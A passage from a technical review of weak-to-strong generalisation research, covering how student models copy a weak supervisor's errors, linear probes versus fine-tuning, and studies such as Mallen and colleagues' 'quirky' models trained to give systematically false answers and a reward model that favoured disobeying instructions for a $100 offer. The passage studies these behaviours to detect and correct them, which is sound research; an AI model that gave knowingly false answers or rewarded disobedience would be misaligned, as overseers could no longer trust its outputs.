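If the student's data has the same minority share as the supervisor's, the last term in the student's formula disappears and the student's error is always lower than the supervisor's. Otherwise it may be higher. For example, with p = 2, R = 20, a balanced test set and a supervisor whose data was 40% minority examples, the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data is also 40% minority, but 2.8 if the share is 10%.

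Balancing the groups in the student's data can increase its error. If the supervisor's data had a 10% minority share, the student's error would be 1 with the same share and 4.2 with balanced data. The supervisor's rule is most reliable near the mix of groups it was trained on, and the student can learn the rule's average error on a different mix as if it were part of the task. When the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the best minority share for the student may differ from the supervisor's.

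This case shows that a fixed representation does not fully protect the student from the supervisor's errors. The student cannot express the supervisor's own group feature at all, so it can't reproduce how the supervisor's answers vary with that feature. It still inherits errors from the feature because it can learn the answers' average effect on the rest of the task.

The theory covers only supervisor errors that shrink towards zero as the supervisor receives more correct labels. They shrink because both models can represent the true function. The theory does not cover a supervisor with a permanent blind spot or a person with a fixed prejudice. Either would keep making the same mistakes however much data it had.

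Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no group labels. After the usual weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict its predictions. They report that this consistently improved results across ten pairs of models, on image datasets with misleading backgrounds or other attributes, when the minority shares differed substantially.

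In 2023, Burns and colleagues had less success with similar ideas. The same type of loss did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues selected examples by the supervisor's confidence, whereas Liu and colleagues used the student's confidence after training. If the student has already corrected some errors, its confidence may be a better guide to which labels are correct, but it will also be confident about any errors it has learned.

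### When freezing the representation helps

Freezing the representation protects a student from copying errors only when those errors are hard to express as a linear function of its activations. Suppose a supervisor is wrong whenever exactly one of two features is present. A probe that can read each feature separately, but no combination of them, cannot fit this pattern. A fine-tuned student could build a new feature that identifies these cases and use it to copy the mistakes. If the errors depend on something the model already represents linearly, such as prompt length or a stated opinion, the probe can copy them too.

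Existing experiments do not show whether probes or fine-tuned students copy more of the supervisor's errors. The published agreement figures for language tasks, chess and preference data come from fine-tuned students, while the SciQ experiment used only probes, with supervisors that were unusually easy to imitate. A direct comparison would train a probe on a model and fine-tune a copy of that model using the same weak labels, then measure how many of the supervisor's errors each repeats.

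## What fine-tuning on weak labels does to the representation

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the representation, on average, even though some of the labels were wrong.

### Probing a model after weak fine-tuning

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, froze it, and fitted a new linear probe to its final activations using correct labels. Averaged over a subset of the paper's language datasets, this probe scored 78%, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning, both with correct labels. Weak fine-tuning therefore closed (78 − 72) / (82 − 72), or 60%, of the gap.

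The 72% and 78% probes were both trained on correct labels and differed only in the representation they used, so the six-point gain comes from the change in representation. The 78% probe used the weakly fine-tuned student's final activations and was noticeably more accurate than the student itself. Part of the student's error must therefore have been in its readout, where the weak labels had led to a worse linear boundary than the probe's.

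A toy example with invented numbers shows how weak fine-tuning can both strengthen a model's representation of the truth and teach it the supervisor's bias. Let t be +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Suppose the pretrained model represents the truth as 0.6t plus random noise with variance 1, so a probe that reads this feature is right 73% of the time. Weak fine-tuning strengthens the feature to 0.8t plus the same noise. It also adds a feature e, equal to +1 or −1, for some habit of the supervisor's that is unrelated to the truth, and the student's score becomes 0.8t + noise + 0.5e. The student is right 90% of the time when e has the same sign as t and 62% when it has the opposite sign, or 76% overall. A new probe trained on correct labels gives e no weight and is right 79% of the time.

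The gradient suggests why flawed labels can strengthen the correct feature. The derivative of the loss with respect to the representation is (p − y) w, so training pushes the representation of an example labelled "yes" along w and that of an example labelled "no" in the opposite direction. The model computes every representation with the same weights, so similar inputs tend to move together, in the direction set by the majority of their labels. A mislabelled example therefore tends to move in the correct direction if most similar inputs are labelled correctly, but in the wrong direction if the supervisor mislabels the whole group.

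This is not yet a way to train a model with weak labels alone, because the final probe used correct ones. The result also leaves open what caused the improvement:

- The weak labels may have made existing knowledge more prominent, which is how Burns and colleagues interpret it, or they may have taught the model something new.
- Training on text from the task may have helped regardless of the labels. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same inputs with shuffled labels, then probing it, would test this.
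- Fine-tuning may only have carried through to the final layer an answer that an earlier layer already represented linearly.

Another of their experiments makes the second possibility more plausible. Before weak-to-strong training on the ChatGPT preference data, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point where the student did best against the correct answers, PGR reached about 30% to 40%. However, people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the text may have given the student examples of good answers.

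### Retraining the last layer after biased training

Burns and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on misleading training data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained image classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, the background usually matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

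A classifier trained on images whose backgrounds matched the birds 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the backgrounds always matched, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but that classifier still scored 94% on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a classifier trained only on such images. It had learned to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background when one was present.

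Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one to a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. They did this on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to identify a person's hair colour, and gender is the misleading cue. In MultiNLI, the task is to identify how two sentences are logically related, and words such as "never" are misleading. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the misleading cue is whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims. For the last two, they used BERT, a language model released in 2018.

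| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Average, original | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they reflect the mix of groups in the training data, where the misleading cue does help. The worst-group scores are close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI, for example.

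A new readout can only use what the network represents. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a picture that was harder to classify in its bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the network scored 0% on images where the two halves disagreed. A new readout could recover the bottom half well when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. In another test, an image classifier relied on shape rather than texture in 21.4% of cases where the two conflicted. Training a new last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the entire network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

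Unlike weak-to-strong training, the work by Kirichenko and colleagues used correct labels, and the bias came from which examples were common. Even when every background matched, the bird predicted the label as well as the background did. If a weak supervisor labelled the pictures by background alone, then on data where 95% of backgrounds match, the background would predict its labels perfectly and the bird only 95% of the time, so training would favour the background even more. Good features after biased training therefore don't guarantee good features after weak supervision. The 78% result is more direct evidence, although it comes from averages over one set of tasks.

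### Fine-tuning first and probing second

Burns and colleagues proposed but did not test a two-stage method based on their result. The first stage fine-tunes the model on weak labels to make the desired concept more linear. The second freezes the model and applies weak-to-strong methods that work with probes. This second stage would take little compute and have far fewer possible solutions to search through than another round of fine-tuning.

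Fitting a new probe to the same weak labels would achieve little. If fine-tuning has reached a minimum of its loss, the student's readout is already the best unpenalised probe for those labels on that representation. Fine-tuning usually stops earlier, so a new probe could differ from the readout, but only by fitting the weak labels, including their errors, more closely.

The second stage therefore needs another source of information. This could be a different loss, such as the confidence loss, or a search for a direction that gives consistent answers without labels, as Wen and colleagues' agents did before fine-tuning their student. It is unclear whether such methods would work better on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels, because the supervisor's errors may have become linear and consistent too.

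A small number of trusted labels would be the most direct solution. Work on spurious correlations gives some practical guidance. Kirichenko and colleagues had few balanced examples compared with features, so they used a penalty that sets many of the readout's weights to zero. They fitted ten readouts to different balanced samples and averaged them. Fitting to new examples worked much better than reusing the training data, perhaps because a network can represent memorised examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

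They also knew which cue was misleading and could balance the data accordingly. Someone overseeing a strong model may not know where the weak supervisor fails, and trusted labels on examples the supervisor already gets right would do little to correct its errors. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that avoids balancing by hand by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the model has a high loss. When the labels are correct, those are often examples where the misleading cue fails, but with weak labels they could be examples where the student is right and the supervisor wrong, so the method might reinforce the supervisor's mistakes.

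*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies a similar two-stage method. It fine-tunes a strong model with LoRA on weak labels, then on a separate set of high-quality examples. Each stage stops based on validation performance. One variant uses the model's confidence after the first stage to choose which examples should receive high-quality labels. But the second stage changes the representation again, so the method does not show whether weak fine-tuning made the concept linear enough for a probe. To test this, one could train a probe on the frozen model after the first stage, using the high-quality labels, and compare it with further fine-tuning on the same labels. Comparing that probe with one trained on the original model with the same labels would show whether the first stage had helped at all.

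### Theories in which the features move

Theories that treat the student's representation as fixed cannot explain why the representation improves. Four theoretical studies allow it to change, and they make different assumptions about what the student has learned before training on weak labels.

Oh and colleagues start with an untrained student. Each input in their setup has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The hard signals can appear with either sign for the same label, so a linear supervisor, which adds up its responses to the patches, cannot learn them. It mislabels half of the inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a small convolutional network that can use separate filters for the two signs.

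The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds. The supervisor labels these correctly because it recognises the easy signal, and those correct labels also teach the student what the hard signal means. Let n be the number of weak labels, b the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, ν the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. When data is scarce, the outcome depends on

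n b² ν⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

When the expression is above one constant, the student fits all its weak labels and still classifies new inputs almost perfectly. When it is below another constant, the student also fits all the labels, but its error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs that have only hard signals. In the simulations, the expression was about 0.5 with 75 labels and 13.5 with 2,000. The student's final accuracy was close to the supervisor's 85.1% with 75 labels and higher with 2,000.

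With 20,000 labels, the student became nearly perfect early in training and then got worse. At the early stopping time in the theorem, the student classifies every training example correctly, including those the supervisor mislabelled. The theorem does not cover later training, but the error p − y (predicted probability minus label) offers a possible explanation for the decline. Once the student fits the correctly labelled examples, their errors shrink towards zero, while errors on the mislabelled examples stay near 1 or −1. The wrong labels then dominate the gradient and can undo what the student learned.

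They also tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, some made very faint, with the task of telling even digits from odd. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This pattern fits the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by up to about 4 points between the five runs, so the later decline may be noise.

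This model is far from a language model, because it has no pretraining and relies on neatly separated signals and noise. The theorems also require inputs with both kinds of signal to be much more common than inputs with only hard signals, although the simulations used equal shares. The model still shows that a fine-tuned student can learn a feature from weak labels that it did not have before, so success with fine-tuning does not prove that the labels elicited a feature the student already had.

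Yao and colleagues, in their 2026 study of pretraining, consider a concept for which the correct answer is f(v · x), where v is an unknown direction and f is a function without a simple linear or quadratic trend. A randomly initialised model fails to learn v from a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even when the labels are correct. This is consistent with the results of Oh and colleagues, whose hard signals are easier for gradient descent to find.

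In this model, pretraining means finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to v, training on weak labels can bring the student closer. After T steps, its expected squared distance from v is at most about

(1 − c)^T D₀ + [1 − (1 − c)^T] D∞

Here D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region where the theorem applies, c is a small rate that depends on the step size, and D∞ is a floor that further training cannot get below. The floor includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures how much the supervisor's errors bias the average gradient and μ measures how strongly the correct labels pull the student towards v. The proof guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around v for the functions examined, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

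The theorem is a limited explanation of why students beat their supervisors, because it guarantees an improvement only over a supervisor whose direction lies outside the region. The supervisor's direction fits its own labels perfectly, so the average gradient there is zero. If that direction lies inside the region, the paper's inequality implies that its squared distance from v is at most φ²/μ², which is below the student's floor. In the simulations, well-initialised students quickly beat their supervisor, then drifted back towards its level of error. The language-model experiments in the same study used a linear head on a frozen model, so they don't test this theory, in which the features move.

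In Moniri and Hassani (2025), *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pretraining supplies the hard part of a task and the supervisor supplies the easy part. Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, while vocabulary and grammar are easier but specific to the language. The correct answer is

y = f(β₁ · x) + g(β₂ · x)

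where β₁ is the easy direction and β₂ the hard one. A task-specific function f with a linear trend is easy because the average of y x, which determines the first gradient step, then points along β₁. If g has no linear trend, it contributes nothing to this average. For instance, with g(t) = t² − 1 and t normally distributed, the average of g(t) t is zero.

A randomly initialised supervisor therefore picks up only the easy direction, β₁, in its first step. The student starts with the hard direction, β₂, from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani prove that one step on the supervisor's labels adds β₁ while β₂ remains, though they warn that too much training could make the student forget β₂. Their result is a plausible account of how a general-purpose model might combine its own abilities with a specialist's knowledge. But the theory covers only one step in a two-layer network and assumes that the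 student already has β₂. The proof shows that the weights contain both directions, but it doesn't show that the student's answers are more accurate.

Awano and Suzuki assume less knowledge at the start and follow training for many steps. The true score that their models learn is a sum over K tasks,

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

The student starts with a group of neurons for each task. For the target task, it has only a subspace of s dimensions that contains the correct direction. It generates inputs mostly within that subspace, and the weak model, a specialist in the target task, scores them. The student then trains on a non-linear transformation of those scores. The number of examples needed to find the direction grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the full dimension d. In the simulation, with s = 128 and d = 1,024, the student found the direction within 10,000 steps.

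Awano and Suzuki count this result as weak-to-strong generalisation because the student learns the target task and keeps abilities that its specialist supervisor never had. The theorem doesn't show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task, and the supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student finds the direction. The analysis covers only the first layer of a two-layer network and requires the target function to be symmetric, with r(−t) = r(t).

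### Features that fine-tuning can erase

Awano and Suzuki prove that standard fine-tuning can improve the representation for the target task and damage it for another task that uses a similar direction. The pull on a neuron towards the target direction grows as a power of its existing alignment with that direction. In their simulation, the power is three. The target task's own neurons start with an alignment of about 1/√128, or 0.09, because they encode only the subspace, not the target direction within it. Neurons for a second task start at about 0.3 because the two tasks' directions are correlated.

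Cubing those numbers makes the pull on the second task's neurons about 39 times as strong. This group divides the gradient among eight times as many neurons, which reduces the ratio to about five. These neurons therefore turn towards the target first and lose the direction they learned in pretraining. After 20 million steps, their alignment with the target direction was about 0.8, while the target task's own neurons had still not converged.

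With the weak-to-strong procedure, the second task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their original direction, and target neurons with suitable starting conditions reached about 0.95. Awano and Suzuki prove that the alignment of any neuron for another task falls by at most the order of

‖P w‖² + ε + χ / √s

where w is the neuron's initial direction, P keeps only the part of it inside the target subspace, and ε is the error in learning the target direction. The factor χ is small if the other task has many neurons or contributes little to the total score. The theorem requires χ to be small, so it does not protect a task that has few neurons and contributes a lot to the score.

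In the theory, standard fine-tuning uses correct labels with random noise and draws inputs from all directions equally, while the weak-to-strong student generates inputs almost entirely within the target subspace. The two procedures also transform the labels differently. The student's choice of inputs, not the use of weak labels, helps protect the other features by limiting how strongly training affects the other neurons. Burns and colleagues trained their students on fixed datasets and did not transform the labels this way. But a dataset of film reviews, for example, does not cover all directions equally either, so it is unclear which of the two theoretical procedures better describes ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning.

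Awano and Suzuki also interpret the extra text training that helped on the preference data as concentrating the student's inputs on the target task. They caution that it could move neurons for other tasks towards the target subspace, which would weaken the guarantee. Training the second layer is also a problem because the weak model's scores contain no information about the other tasks, so a standard fit would push the weights on those tasks' neurons towards zero, even if the neurons themselves were intact. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights might prevent this, but they have not proved that it does. Their forgetting theorem applies to only one training algorithm, and they expect explicit regularisation could often avoid the forgetting.

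In support of the theory, Awano and Suzuki cite reports that large language models lose abilities during fine-tuning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. But a model may score lower on another task because its later layers have stopped using a feature that it still represents. Some of the image classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues trained scored 0% on their worst group while still representing the information needed to classify that group.

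A more direct measurement would be to fit probes for many unrelated concepts before and after fine-tuning on weak labels, using the same correct labels each time. Burns and colleagues did this for the concept the student was learning, and the score rose. If scores fell for other concepts, those concepts would have become harder to read linearly from that layer. Probes on earlier layers could help show whether the information was still present.

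## Reaching knowledge beyond what the supervisor can label

If the elicitation hypothesis is right, a strong model already encodes the answers to many questions that its supervisor can't answer. Linear probes and full fine-tuning test this in different ways, and success with either can be weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems.

### Decoding, using and reporting an answer

"The model knows the answer" can mean that a probe can decode the answer from the model's activations, that the model uses the answer to produce its output, or that the model reports the answer when asked.

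A model can represent something without using it. For instance, a probe might decode whether a film reviewer is British, even if this doesn't affect how the model rates the review. To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this with several linear probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). One was a difference-in-means probe, whose weights are the average activation vector of the "yes" examples minus that of the "no" examples. Its direction affected the model's output far more than the direction from logistic regression, although its accuracy on familiar examples was relatively poor. So the direction that best separates the labels may not be the one the model uses.

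A model can also use information without reporting it. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty (reporting what the model believes) from truthfulness (reporting what is correct). A model that repeats a mistake it learned in pretraining is honest but not truthful. Weak-to-strong experiments score answers against the truth, so they measure only truthfulness.

A probe may learn the task itself instead of decoding an answer that the model already represents. Suppose a model's activations record which words a film review contains. A probe can give "superb" a positive weight and "dull" a negative one, add up the weights and classify most reviews correctly. The activations supply only the words, and the probe learns from its labels how they relate to sentiment. This can happen even when the probe is more accurate than its supervisor, since random errors in the weak labels largely average out.

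Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe that predicts them on new text must have learned them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 55% on the control is more likely to have read something the model computed than one that scores 90% and 85%.

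A weak-to-strong version could assign a random "yes" or "no" to each topic in the dataset. The labels must depend on something that recurs in the test data, because no probe can predict a separate coin flip for each example. Even high selectivity is evidence only about what a probe can decode, and does not show that the model uses the answer or would report it.

As another check, Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights and used labels only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Reasonably accurate probes were fairly common among them, so decoding an answer somewhat better than chance is an easy test to pass.

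### Two rules that fit the same labels

A student trained on weak labels could learn to predict what is true or what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues call the second kind of student a "human simulator", a term from earlier theoretical work on superhuman models trained by people.

Suppose a supervisor labels every easy question correctly but only 70% of the hard ones. A student trained on these labels could learn to answer correctly or to imitate the supervisor, errors included. If half of the training questions are hard, correct answers match 85% of the labels and imitation matches all of them, so a student that fits the labels closely enough will imitate. If all the training questions are easy, both rules match every label. Restricting the training data to questions the supervisor can judge therefore removes imitation's advantage, but it doesn't determine which rule the student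 will use on hard questions.

A small model shows what decides the outcome for a probe. Let t be +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let s be the supervisor's verdict in the same form. The representation contains both, with strengths α and β:

h = (α t, β s)

On the easy training questions s equals t, so every example lies at (α, β) or at the opposite point. A probe that starts from zero weights, or has a penalty on large ones, ends up with weights proportional to (α, β). Its score on a new question is then proportional to

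α² t + β² s

When the truth and the supervisor's verdict disagree, the probe follows the stronger feature. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, the verdict counts 2.25 times as much as the truth, so the probe repeats every mistake the supervisor would make.

If fine-tuning could only rescale these two features, and its readout also started from zero, it would reach the same balance as the probe and pick the same rule. When only one rule is linearly readable, a probe tends to follow it, while fine-tuning could build the feature that the other rule needs. Neither procedure is inherently biased towards the truth.

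### Reading correct answers from models that give false ones

Mallen and colleagues trained models to follow two labelling rules that can give different answers. They fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. If the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, the training labels were correct. If "Bob" appeared, the labels contained a systematic error. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one higher than it should be.

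They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The training labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what this model will say", but these differ in Bob's prompts, so the test shows which one the probe learned. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, describes the main difficulty of this approach as finding patterns that carry over to questions whose answers people can't verify.

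The best probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs. The model processed each question once with the answer "true" and once with "false", and the probe received both activation vectors. This probe had an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, where a probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered 75% of the gap between the other two, or 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Mallen and colleagues call this percentage the performance gap recovered (PGR), but they use probes to set both ends of the scale.

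Training the models to give false answers barely hid the correct ones. A probe fitted with correct labels directly to Bob's prompts had an AUC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false output. This is a reason for caution about results from the final layer alone, such as those of the OpenAI probes on language tasks. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which the probe's AUC on familiar data exceeds chance by at least 95% as much as it does at the best layer. This rule needs labels only for questions that a supervisor can judge, although the choice of the earliest layer over the best one is based on the observation that later layers generalised less reliably.

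The researchers also tested methods that rely on logical consistency. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about 1. The probe rarely followed the model's false output, but it recovered only 54% of the gap, compared with 68% for ordinary logistic regression. When the researchers fitted it to all the questions, including the hard ones in Bob's prompts, it recovered only 15%. Labels on easy questions were therefore more useful here than consistency alone.

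In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts did not switch to the model's correct output when applied to Alice's prompts. A probe can therefore also carry a systematic mistake into new contexts, so the labels on the easy questions need to be right.

Averaged over the probing methods, the probes recovered slightly more of the gap in quirky models trained with LoRA (56%) than in fully fine-tuned ones (53%). For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the figures were 76% and 69%. Full fine-tuning on partly false labels may make the truth slightly harder to find, but Mallen and colleagues give no uncertainty for these averages, and contrast-consistent search recovered more in the fully fine-tuned models.

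The experiment is encouraging for probes, but it has two limits. Each model had been trained on correct labels for Alice, which may have made the truth unusually easy to read. A model trained on a supervisor's errors in every context would not have that advantage. The experiment also did not include a fine-tuned student, so it is unknown whether further fine-tuning on Alice's easy questions would have carried over to Bob's hard ones as well as the probes did.

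Even when a probe can't give a reliable answer, the activations may still help flag unusual examples. Mallen and colleagues collected probe outputs across all layers and measured how far new examples were from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of up to 0.95, even though the reference data contained no examples from Bob.

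### Easy examples, hard tests and prompting

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared probes with a form of fine-tuning and with prompting. Their main model was Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023. They trained it on correctly labelled easy questions, tested it on hard ones, and calculated

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

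All three scores are for hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" describe the training examples, and "untrained" is the pretrained model's score without any of them. A value of 1 means training on easy examples helped as much as training on hard ones.

With solved examples in the prompt, the share was between 0.7 and 1 for six measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The share was 0.96 ± 0.10 for grade-school science questions, but 0.72 ± 0.93 for general-knowledge questions that require several facts, which is compatible with both no benefit and full recovery. The share fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade examples.

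Hase and colleagues also report each method's accuracy when the training and test questions covered all levels of difficulty. The probe and QLoRA (LoRA with the frozen weights stored at lower precision) each had 160 training examples, and the prompts contained eight or ten.

| Task | No examples | Prompting | Linear probe | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school science | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
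| High-school and college science and mathematics | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| General knowledge, yes or no | 62.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The probe did at least as well as QLoRA on all three tasks, whereas full fine-tuning led by ten points in the OpenAI experiments. One likely reason is that QLoRA made only about 12 updates, so it had little opportunity to improve the representation. The probe also read a middle layer, not just the last one. Prompting did better than both methods with far fewer examples.

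The probe can only score answers that someone supplies. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the general-knowledge questions, QLoRA reached 75.1% and prompting 72.9%, both outperforming the probe. Hase and colleagues report no probe results on arithmetic word problems, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

One experiment used probes to test what happens when hard labels are less reliable than easy ones. On college questions, training on easy data gave better results than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This suggests that a weak supervisor should sometimes label only the questions it can label reliably, even if the student will have to answer harder ones.

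Hase and colleagues interpret their results as elicitation, meaning that a few easy examples encourage the model to give correct answers to questions of any difficulty. Examples with the right format but trivial content did not explain the effect. But they couldn't rule out that the hard test questions were in the pretraining data. People had also reliably answered all of those questions, so the results are weaker evidence about problems that nobody can solve.

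Burns and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. With correct labels, five examples in the prompt rivalled full fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models, but prompting worked poorly for most smaller ones. With weak labels in the prompt, the largest models again matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better than either prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect prompting benefits more than fine-tuning from similar questions in the pretraining text, so its advantage may shrink on tasks the text doesn't cover.

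The pretrained model is an important baseline because PGR does not include its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor solves 20% of a set of chess puzzles, its student 35% and the ceiling model 60%. The PGR is 0.375, which looks like a modest success. But if the pretrained model could already solve 40%, training on the weak labels made it worse. Replacing the supervisor's score with the pretrained model's, as in the formula above, gives −0.25. Some of the OpenAI chess students did perform worse than their pretrained versions.

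### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of differences between training and test data. They trained reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and created 69 pairs of training and test sets. Some pairs go from easy to hard problems or from programming to history. Others test for a particular mistake. For example, LLaMA-30B fine-tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred a response that disobeyed the instruction if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

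The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the most difficult pairs. Its main score is the gain in accuracy over an untrained baseline, divided by the best accuracy the model reaches when trained on data like the test set. The baseline picks the response that the pretrained model predicts better. The highest possible average score is about 48%.

The best method was a readout called mass mean shift, which is based on the same difference in means that Mallen and colleagues tested. It scored 12%, and LoRA scored 4%. The readout's probabilities were also somewhat better calibrated under the shifts. On test data that resembled the training data, LoRA was more accurate, at 94% compared with 86% for the readout.

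This is some of the most direct evidence that a readout can generalise better than fine-tuning, but the comparison favours the readout. Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 pairs partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. The two methods tied at 7% in a separate average over shifts that only make the test data very different, while the readout led by 14% to 9% on shifts designed to expose particular mistakes. The readout was also close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs.

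The fine-tuned model's mistakes suggest that it learned a rule other than following instructions. Across all the test sets, it agreed with the untrained baseline 70% of the time but was right only 66% of the time. The training labels fit both "follows the instruction" and other rules, such as "sounds like a helpful person on the internet". A student can therefore learn something other than the truth or the supervisor's judgement.

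Kumar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image models and explained part of it in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On six test sets that resembled the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. On ten test sets that differed from the training images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and probing 66.2%. The largest difference came when models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and probing 79.7%.

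The explanation is feature distortion, which a two-number example can illustrate. Let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂, and suppose that the pretrained model already has the right feature:

h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1

The student's score is v h, with v starting at zero. x₂ is zero in all the training data. A probe learns v = 1 and gives the right answer everywhere, including when x₂ is not zero.

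Fine-tuning changes b₁ and b₂ as well as v. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1. But v and b₁ grow together, and with very small steps v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training ends when v b₁ = 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The student's answer is then

x₁ + 0.79 x₂

The fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly but is wrong when x₂ matters. Fine-tuning improved the feature's fit to familiar inputs, and the readout adapted to that change, but the part of the feature for unfamiliar inputs stayed the same.

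Fine-tuning outperforms a linear probe on familiar data when the pretrained feature is imperfect. If the feature were x₁ + 0.5x₂ and both numbers varied in training, no value of v could correct it, but fine-tuning could by raising b₂ relative to b₁.

The example also shows why Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT, which trains a probe before fine-tuning. If v starts at 1, there is no error left, so fine-tuning doesn't change the feature. In their experiments on a dataset of animal photographs, LP-FT moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. The theory also predicts that ordinary fine-tuning moves the features of familiar examples further than those of unfamiliar ones. It did, but only slightly, with average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167.

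Fine-tuning still did worse than probing when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test data to choose when to stop training and what learning rate to use, averaging 61.3% against 67.1%. But probing is not always better when the test data differ from the training data. On a set of images collected to match the training data closely, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and probing 82.7%. Fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained features were poor.

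All of this work used correct labels, so distortion doesn't depend on wrong ones and could also affect a student whose supervisor labels only easy questions. It might explain part of LoRA's weak result on GENIES, where the reward models started with a random final layer, though Clymer and colleagues did not test this. It should matter less for the OpenAI language students, whose readouts started from the unembedding weights. With weak labels, the probe's advantage on unfamiliar data also depends on whether the supervisor's mistakes are linearly readable, which the image experiments didn't examine.

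### Models that withhold ability

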